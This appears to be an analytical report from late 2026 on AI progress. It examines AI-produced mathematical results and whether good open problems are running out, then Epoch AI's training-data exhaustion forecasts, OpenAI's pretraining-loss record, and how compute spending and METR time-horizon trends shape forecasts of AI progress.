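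Most of the problems the models tried were still too hard for them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a success rate of 9%. Of the results, 63% solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. A typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

The results also include 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. That is 18%, twice the success rate for all the problems OpenAI posed, so by October AI had not worked its way up from obscure problems to famous ones. In the apple-picking model, a low apple is one that an agent finds easy, even if people have struggled with it for decades.

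### Did progress come in jumps?

The cleanest test gave several models the same problems and the same budget. Bloom chose 68 important and difficult Erdős problems for Epoch AI from the 652 still open in August. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its answer in Lean. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. A model that can reach more problems should produce a result like this, although two problems are a small gain.

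Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems, but total spending rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. In all, 14 of the 20 attempts on the five solved problems succeeded, at a cost of $47 to $1,384 each. All 172 attempts on the other problems failed. So most problems were either cheap to solve or out of reach, which is close to the model's assumption, but Astra solved a few only on some attempts.

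Writing the answers in Lean probably made Astra seem less capable than it was. The proof that settled the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean.

Spending more can extend AI's reach a little, which the exhaustion model does not allow for. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems with known solutions of up to 12 pages, ran its third round in October. GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that organises repeated work by the same model, solved 9 for $1,888, about fifty times as much. A third system, built on the weaker model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none.

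Announcement dates are much worse evidence of jumps. OpenAI announced its 372 results together, but the papers Aaronson lists carry dates from 23 September to 5 October. A company that saves up results can make steady progress look like a jump, and several companies publishing at different times can also hide real jumps. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes putting off a blog post two weeks in a row because major news kept arriving.

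On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. OpenAI released its own later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different bounds, so the companies probably found them independently. The same-day releases would make sense if both companies' models had recently become capable enough to find a proof. But OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and published it only because Anthropic had.

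The Riemann hypothesis also doesn't fit the picture of problems as whole apples well. It says that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie within 1/2 of that line, and AI had cut this to 3/8 before the full proof. Tao had said early in the year that AI tools either solved a problem or failed, and were very bad at partial progress. If they can now make step-by-step progress on a hard problem, agents can bring more problems within reach between model releases, and progress will be smoother than the apple model predicts.

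The model's other prediction is that people will again do most of the useful searching once agents have solved the easier problems, but there has been little time for this to happen. Epoch AI's September test already included two generations of Claude Fable and three of GPT, all recent enough to be worth comparing.

### METR's record of discoveries

METR, where Cunningham and Shetty work, also looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery. For its August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, it collected public records from many fields and checked whether their trends had changed since January. METR judged that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but was hard to measure.

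Old lists of problems give the fairest counts, because the problems weren't chosen with AI in mind. The mathematician Ben Green has kept a list of 100 problems since 2018, and 13 of them were settled between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By August 2026, two more had been settled, along with half of a third. AI was responsible for one of the two and for the half. AI also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that Stephen Smale set for the twenty-first century. But it had solved none of the 78 problems on a well-known list in computational geometry.

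Solutions to Erdős problems rose more clearly in 2026, but METR had to infer their dates from the papers that reported them. Solutions had also risen in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743 a month, but AI makes papers much easier to write.

The doubt about mathematics did not last. In August, METR counted six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, unchanged since 2003. By the end of November, AI had solved two of the six, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

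METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven records of algorithms getting faster or better. For example, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model in only one small change. In the nanoGPT contest, where people compete to train a small language model in the least time, AI contributed to five improvements, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress. Cunningham and Shetty put two of them at about 1% each, compared with 21% for Muon, a training method that people invented. AI did better in a similar image recognition contest, cutting the record time by 23%, but METR considers this unexceptional by the contest's past standards.

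METR found the result puzzling, because AI had beaten the best known solutions to several individual optimisation problems, and suggests that people may have spent less on these searches than on finding software flaws, where the pace of discovery did accelerate sharply. AI companies may also be finding faster algorithms and keeping them secret.

The apple-picking model suggests another explanation for a flat trend. If people have already found 90% of the possible improvements to a program, agents that can reach half of the rest can add at most 5% of the total. Noise in the record could easily hide a gain that small. In this model, a flat trend means either that few improvements are left or that agents cannot reach those that remain.

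Matrix multiplication was one of METR's seven flat records, and OpenAI's October result showed that there was still plenty of room for improvement. The other six mostly measure practical performance, which a theoretical breakthrough doesn't necessarily improve. OpenAI's release also includes a faster way to multiply whole numbers, which broke a barrier dating from the 1960s. It reduces the running time from proportional to n log n to proportional to n(log n)^p, where p is about 0.9999999999999. Even for numbers a billion digits long, the smaller exponent saves less than a trillionth of the work.

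### Are good problems running out?

The day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and might make them scarce. Anyone can invent as many problems as they like, but Tao argues that good ones can still run short, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. For example, nobody has worked out the digit of pi at position 10^10^10, but doing so would teach mathematicians nothing. A fruitful problem has to lead to new insights or connect with other questions. It also has to be hard enough that known techniques do not settle it at once, but easy enough that people learn something from attempting it.

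The argument depends on which problems Tao counts as part of the stock. The stock is infinite if it includes every possible question, but it may be quite small if it includes only fruitful problems, and AI is drawing on those much faster than people did.

Tao also thinks AI reduces the supply of new problems that replace the solved ones. People who spend years on a problem usually discover others. Two days after the first warning, Tao (2026) wrote that when AI goes straight to the answer, mathematicians lose the lessons, the collaborations and the "new targets located".

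A month later, Tao sounded more optimistic in *Math 2.0*, a set of lecture slides (Tao, 2026). He points out that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing, and that the frontiers of mathematics "will always continue to expand" because there are infinitely many problems and no limit to their difficulty.

These statements are compatible, because the October one is about how many theorems are left to prove and the September one is about how many of them would teach people something. AI can go on proving theorems forever while each new theorem teaches people less. A forecaster who counts solved problems would then see no decline, much as steady catch rates hid the loss of cod. Tao makes a similar point in the slides, where he calls problem-solving only a proxy for the more valuable aims of mathematics. The proxy worked well while proofs were scarce,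 but he now thinks that pursuing it blindly does harm.

The October release gives some idea of how quickly even the known problems could run out. If each release of that size solved 9% of the problems still open, about half would be left after seven releases. The pace could be slower if AI's reach stopped rising, or faster if it kept rising as it did in 2026.

Some forecasts were much bolder. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted more than 1,000 proved conjectures a month and at least a million by the end of the year, by which point about 99% of current questions would be solved. Going from 1,000 in August to a total of a million by December would take more than fivefold growth every month. OpenAI's success rate of 9% in October suggests that he was far too optimistic about how many questions AI could solve. He did define his stock clearly, since he counted only the questions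 open at the time and expected people to ask new ones.

### Where new problems might come from

The first evidence on whether AI proofs refill the stock of open problems is mixed. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its many citations often irrelevant. This is close to what Tao fears, because mathematicians can't find new problems in a proof they can't follow.

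But Moshkovitz also found a new kind of code in the proof and thought there was a lot to learn from it. OpenAI reports that its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. The company has an interest in saying so, but other mathematicians can easily check whether such work exists.

Some solutions raise new questions. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of a certain kind. OpenAI's model proved that it could, which most experts had not expected. The proof gives no efficient way to build the oracle, so finding one is now an open problem. Aaronson thinks a solution could matter for many other questions in quantum computing.

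New problems are also of little use to the field if the people who find them keep them secret. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, worries that mathematicians will stop sharing ideas because anyone with a good AI model could finish the work first. Some of his colleagues say they will no longer post preprints, and he now advises his students to be careful about discussing unfinished work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a major result of their own because of rumours that AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

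Auffinger also sees biology as a source of problems that doesn't depend on the old lists. Biologists often ask him questions that need new mathematics. Attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift over time led mathematicians to study new kinds of random processes. Biology now produces large amounts of complex data that existing methods handle poorly, and AI might make it easier for mathematicians to move into such fields.

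Other mathematicians never relied much on famous problems. Baez (2026) says that he thinks about things that interest him but don't quite make sense, until they do. He quotes the mathematician Marcolli, who compares mathematics to the arts and considers AI solutions almost irrelevant to it. People who work this way are in little danger of running out of things to work on. Their attitude is less helpful to a young researcher whose career depends on solving problems that others recognise as hard.

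The computer scientist Amit Sahai expects a shortage of mathematicians rather than of problems. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) argues that AI already produces beautiful new ideas and will produce them faster than people can absorb them. He imagines research groups spending a term or a year on a single set of these ideas, which would take far more mathematicians than there are now. If such groups found new problems as they worked, they would restore some of the refill of open problems that Tao expects mathematics to lose, but only as fast as people can learn the ideas.

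All this assumes that people will go on choosing the problems. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026), expects human expertise to remain essential for identifying promising questions and supplying key ideas. Sahai's experience already casts doubt on whether people will be essential for supplying key ideas. Predictions about what AI cannot do in mathematics have also held up poorly. Litt doubted early in the year that models could solve problems requiring creativity, but wrote in September that they were resolving major open questions on their own. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) finds it hard to imagine the trend lasting another year, but expects that it will. If AI also becomes good at spotting fruitful problems, it could refill the stock itself, at a speed no longer limited by how fast people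 learn.

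## Training text: a predicted shortage and what followed

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, using an enormous collection of writing. For years developers improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Datasets grew much faster than people could write, so in 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, forecast that the text would run out between 2026 and 2032. In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining began to improve about seven times faster than before.

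Training does not use up text as burning uses up oil, because the next model can train on the same pages. The stock of text only limits how large a dataset can get. Once datasets include all of it, they stop growing, but models keep the abilities they learned from it.

### How Epoch AI estimated the stock and the date

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision moved the date to 2028.

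The revised version measures text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with 100 tokens making up about 80 English words. It starts with the number of web pages in Google's index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain, so the researchers repeated the calculation with a range of values for each. They got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

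They then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. Much of the web is too poor to be useful for training, and filtering experiments suggested that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without much loss of performance. But developers can also train on the same text several times, and earlier experiments had found that this could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped this multiple at 5, because each further pass adds less and the highest figures would need very wasteful training. If developers keep 20% of the 510 trillion tokens and repetition triples its value, the stock is about 300 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give this as their headline figure in a summary also called *Will we run out of data?*, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

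In 2024 the largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the time needed to reach 300 trillion is given by

10 × 2.4^t = 300, so t = ln 30 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years

which puts the date in 2028. With a stock of 100 trillion tokens it would take 2.6 years, and with 1,000 trillion 5.3 years. A tenfold difference in the stock therefore moves the date by less than three years. Refill makes even less difference, because the researchers expected the amount of text on the web to grow by at most 10% a year.

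The published range of 2026 to 2032 also allows for uncertainty about growth in dataset size, and it includes a second projection based on computing power. For a given amount of computing, developers get the best model by using about 20 tokens for each parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a dataset of D tokens calls for about

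6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D² operations

By this formula, 400 trillion tokens correspond to about 5 × 10^28 operations, a level the researchers expected developers to reach in 2028. Because the formula squares the amount of text, a hundredfold increase in computing requires only ten times as much text.

Many developers use more text than this rule recommends, a practice called overtraining, because a smaller model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of 5, but only until 2025 if by a factor of 100.

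### Why the date moved by four years

The 2022 forecast assumed that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, split roughly equally between web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated sources, which made the estimated stock five times as large. Models could also train on the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. These two findings account for most of the increase in the estimate from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens.

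The thirtyfold increase came from researchers counting more text as usable and learning to get more out of each page, rather than from people writing thirty times as much. Fracking had similarly expanded the stock of recoverable US oil.

The forecast of demand was good. Datasets reached about 10 trillion tokens by 2024, which matched Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of the entire stock. That estimate was too low by a factor of 30, but because datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year, correcting it delayed the projected exhaustion of the stock by only four years.

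### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate it. For each token in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then averages the results.

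According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or a probability of 40%. A later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

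The earlier part of the record looks much like a stock running out. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Anyone who expected a shortage of text could have taken this as confirmation.

The record has several weaknesses:

- **The test text.** OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they might have improved more on this test than on ordinary writing. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the choice between code and web text made little difference to a similar analysis of 19 models whose files are public. That is reassuring, but OpenAI's models may behave differently.
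- **The units.** OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new method splits a passage into 90 tokens instead of 100, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.0 per token instead of 0.9. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden real progress in 2024, though it would not explain the sharp fall in 2026.
- **The number of models.** With so few points, one or two unusual models could move the break or change the slope. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

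A second company, Anthropic, has now published its record, and its loss has also fallen over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test data and units.

Lower loss doesn't translate directly into ability. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that lower loss can be a poor guide to which model is better. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indexes of AI capability do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

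### How developers can get around a shortage

A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 helps to separate the possible explanations:

**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the dataset. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

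If D stops growing, developers can still shrink the middle term by making the model larger, but the last term stays the same. The two terms are about equal when developers follow the 20-token rule, so an enormous model would remove roughly half of the loss above E by nearly eliminating the middle term. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated (0.34 for α and 0.28 for β), getting the same reduction by halving both terms would take a model 8 times as large and 12 times as much text, or about 100 times as much computing. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that larger models alone could provide the equivalent of another hundredfold increase in computing before progress levelled off.

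Other methods enlarge the stock of text (a higher D), get more from each token (a lower B), or replace text with a different kind of training.

| Method | Effect on the stock | Can it lower pretraining loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting filtered web text | Enlarges it | Yes |
| Synthetic text | Enlarges it | Yes, if the text is good enough |
| Selecting the most useful text | Stretches it | Yes |
| Repeating text | Stretches it | Yes, but less with each pass |
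| Larger models and better methods | Stretch it | Yes |
| Training on checked tasks | Replaces it | No |

### Better text or better models?

The best public evidence on selection comes from a September 2026 experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose a published model design and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest budget of 10^19 operations, the improvement in data between 2019 and 2025 was worth as much as 12.0 times more computing, and the improvement in model design was worth 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth roughly 44 times more computing.

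The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web, with pages selected by a program trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

The models were probably too small to run short of text, so the result does not prove that developers have overcome the shortage. Under the 20-token rule, training with 10^19 operations takes only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 dataset contained. If Patel and Han stayed near that rule, their twelvefold gain came from better text rather than more of it.

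Patel and Han also warn that larger models may gain less from filtering. Bad pages do more harm to a small model because its capacity is limited, whereas a large one can learn something useful from almost any page. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it more often. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a small, excellent dataset work less well than training on a larger, rougher one, so developers can't push both filtering and repetition to their limits.

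The tests may exaggerate the gain from data. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models score higher when the words in their training text resemble those in the test, so some of the newer datasets' advantage could come from that resemblance. The small scale may also have made model design look less important than it is. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Patel and Han agree that the main value of better designs was to make very large runs possible.

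### What could explain the fall in 2026

Repeating training text does little to explain how developers avoided the predicted shortage, because Epoch AI had already included repetition in its estimate of 300 trillion tokens. It could explain more only if developers have found much better ways to repeat text than those of 2024.

Synthetic text, which AI models write for other models to train on, could matter much more because it has no obvious limit. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Patel and Han say that AI companies now use it widely, but they did not test this claim. OpenAI's record covers code, one of the fields where synthetic text worked early, so synthetic text is a plausible explanation for the fall, but the published record does not show how much of the fall it caused.

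A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI caught up on work it had failed to do earlier. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that the company had been unable to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together, and the break in the loss curve falls at almost the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then used computing power it previously couldn't.

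Catching up is probably the best explanation for the timing. It accounts for both the flat years and the sudden fall without any change in the supply of text. GPT-4.5 fits too. It was larger than OpenAI's other models of the time and had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, so a bigger model could already do better during the flat years. But catching up doesn't explain where the text for the larger runs came from, and as Raschka points out, OpenAI's chart omits the computing power used for each model. Without that, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of more computing from the effect of better text or methods.

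### Training on tasks that a computer can check

In one form of reinforcement learning, developers let a pretrained model attempt problems, check its answers automatically and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program. Progress is then limited by the supply of good problems and computing power, and developers need much less new human writing.

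Such training helps explain why AI kept improving while pretraining loss was flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This training cannot explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because OpenAI measures that loss on the model as it was before this stage.

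In Ivanov's study of public models, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same pretraining loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models overall. This suggests that about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found, on three of its four measures, that progress sped up when developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. The exception was a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on tasks of this kind. If that explains the exception, these substitutes for more text work well only on the kinds of task that developers train for.

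Developers would probably rely even more on reinforcement learning if pretraining became harder to improve. Villalobos and colleagues noted that AI companies spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. A legal or voluntary limit on pretraining loss would create a similar incentive. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects to such a limit partly because companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning.

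How far this substitution can go is uncertain. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If the models are not good enough, progress on checked tasks will eventually slow unless pretraining also keeps improving.

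### Was the forecast wrong?

The 2022 forecast was wrong about the date because it counted too little of the web as usable. The 2024 forecast is harder to judge. Villalobos and colleagues predicted that if datasets kept growing as they had, they would match the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They thought that progress after 2030 would need new techniques and expected developers to find them, so they did not predict that AI would stop improving. Rapid progress in 2026 is therefore no evidence against their forecast, although it is evidence against predictions that AI was about to stall for lack of text.

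The leading companies do not publish the size of their datasets, so it is unclear whether developers have already reached the limit. Patel and Han write that leading models are overtrained by a factor of up to 100. Developers who consistently overtrained by that much would have used the whole stock by 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If that happened, OpenAI's loss fell sharply after the text had run out, so the substitutes work very well. If the companies used less text, they may still have plenty of human writing left, and the hardest part of the argument remains untested.

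That part is about whether synthetic text can replace human writing across all subjects, including those where no computer can check the answer. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think it can't. But they point out that people are not producing another internet's worth of text, and that selection can improve a fixed dataset only so much. If synthetic text adds little, the largest source of gains in their experiment will eventually run out.

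## Computing power and the pace of AI progress

Most ways around a shortage of training text, such as larger models, synthetic text and reinforcement learning, need more computing power. The computing power used to train leading models has grown three- to fourfold a year, mainly because developers keep spending more on it. Spending cannot grow that fast for another decade, because it would exceed the world's total income. Many forecasters therefore expect AI progress to slow around 2030, unless AI systems have begun to speed up their own development by then.

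### How a limit on spending changes a forecast

Forecasters often measure progress in effective computing, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, effective computing doubles even though the hardware is the same. By rough estimates, effective computing has recently grown about tenfold a year.

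Suppose a milestone, such as AI that can replace human AI researchers, is equally likely to need anywhere from 0 to 10 more factors of ten in effective computing. Each year adds 1.0 factor of ten, 0.6 from growing spending and 0.4 from better methods. After five years, companies stop increasing their spending but keep paying the same enormous sum each year.

| Year | Chance if the trend holds | Chance if spending levels off |
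|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | 58% |
| 10 | 100% | 70% |
| 15 | 100% | 90% |

By year 10 the inputs have added 5 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.4 = 7 factors, which gives a 70% chance that the milestone has arrived. The remaining 30% is spread over another seven and a half years. If the milestone hasn't arrived by year 5, the chance that it arrives in year 6 is 8%, compared with 20% if spending had kept growing. A forecaster who expects spending to level off should therefore think the milestone will come either fairly soon or much later.

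Lifland and Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment to a real forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Their 2025 scenario, AI 2027, described a takeoff during 2027 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent. In February 2026, they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in the computing power used for training and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay the takeoff further unless AI sped up the research.

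### How much room is left

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, and Todd doubted that this could last. Its growth slowed to about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

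Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold growth a year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would pass world income, a little over $100 trillion a year, in less than five years. It would reach a tenth of world income only a year and a half earlier, so the date doesn't depend much on what share anyone considers realistic.

Forecasters in 2025 estimated that an AI data centre campus would cost about $40 billion per gigawatt of electric power, mostly for computing equipment. They expected single companies to complete 1-gigawatt campuses in 2026 and 5-gigawatt ones between 2028 and 2031. If the 5-gigawatt campuses are finished in 2028, the largest campus will have grown 2.2-fold a year. Continuing at that pace would mean a 25-gigawatt campus costing $1 trillion in 2030 and a 125-gigawatt one costing $5 trillion in 2032. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average, so the 125-gigawatt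 campus would need about a quarter of the country's electricity. Companies can spread one training run over several sites, which reduces the load on each local grid but not the total power needed.

Better chips used to cut the price of computing by about 30% a year, so a fixed budget bought 1.4 times as much each year. If this continues after spending levels off, it adds about 0.15 factors of ten a year and raises the chance of the milestone by year 10 from 70% to 78%. But Todd reports that in spring 2026 the price had risen by 30% in four months, which suggests that chip factories were not keeping up with demand. After a 30% price rise, a doubled budget buys only 1.5 times as much computing, compared with 2.9 times after a 30% fall.

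Todd's figures also imply that the world had the equivalent of roughly 10 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, and that each could run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers. A company can outbid its rivals for existing chips, but once it has a large share of them, its computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production does.

A developer who raises reinforcement learning's share of training computing from 1% to 50% can do 50 times as much of it without buying more chips. Raising the share beyond 50% can at most double the amount again. xAI's Grok 4 had apparently come close to 50% by mid-2025.

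Developers would therefore have room to increase spending and power use until about 2030, but some may already have used up most of their room to scale up reinforcement learning.

### Was the faster trend since 2024 a one-off?

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is a 3.3-fold increase each year, about the same as the increase in computing power used to train AI models.

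The trend then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. With the revised tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was between three and four months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Some forecasters thought the faster pace was temporary. Developers had at first used very little computing for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing. Once reinforcement learning made up a large share of the total, it could grow only as fast as the total did, so these forecasters expected the seven-month doubling time to return in 2026 or 2027. Models would keep their gains. Two years of doubling every three and a half months makes the time horizon about 11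 times as long as two years of doubling every seven months would, which equals two extra years of progress at the slower pace.

Curve fitting supports part of this account. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of its measures of capability and tested them on later models. On the three measures that had accelerated, two straight lines worked best, one for older models and one for models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. A catch-up would explain the jump, but would explain the steeper line only if it later flattened.

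Greenblatt's evidence is less favourable. He had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might raise the time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. Developers did greatly increase reinforcement learning, but no very large jump followed, and METR measured GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The faster trend might also have come from developers letting models use more computing power on each task, which would become too expensive if it continued. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this explanation. A reader of the piece proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does.

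Progress may also have sped up less than it appeared to. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that models influence which tests people build, so two measures that accelerate together may share a distortion. However, the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found is a poor explanation. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the time horizon should have risen fastest within that range. But it took over a year to rise from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 to about 9 with GPT-4o, and it kept growing quickly after passing 30 minutes.

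ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested another weakness, the uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a plausible systematic error could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that doubles every task's estimated length doubles every time horizon but does not change the doubling time. The result could change if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

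### What happened to the predicted slowdown

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon of any model, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

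That single result could not settle the question. From a starting point of five hours, a seven-month doubling time would give 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6, and a three-and-a-half-month doubling time would give 8.2. METR's 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in March was slightly more informative, because the bottom of its range, 8.5 hours, was above the 7.4 hours that the slower trend predicts.

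Todd suggested that Mythos might be a one-off. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it was probably about five times as large. Anthropic could not keep increasing the computing power it used for training by that much every few months.

Evidence from later in the year makes a general slowdown in 2026 unlikely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a separate METR investigation estimated that capabilities at Anthropic in October 2026 were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period already included the faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, prefers to read the same data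 as a jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models, followed by growth that was still 1.63 times as fast as before.

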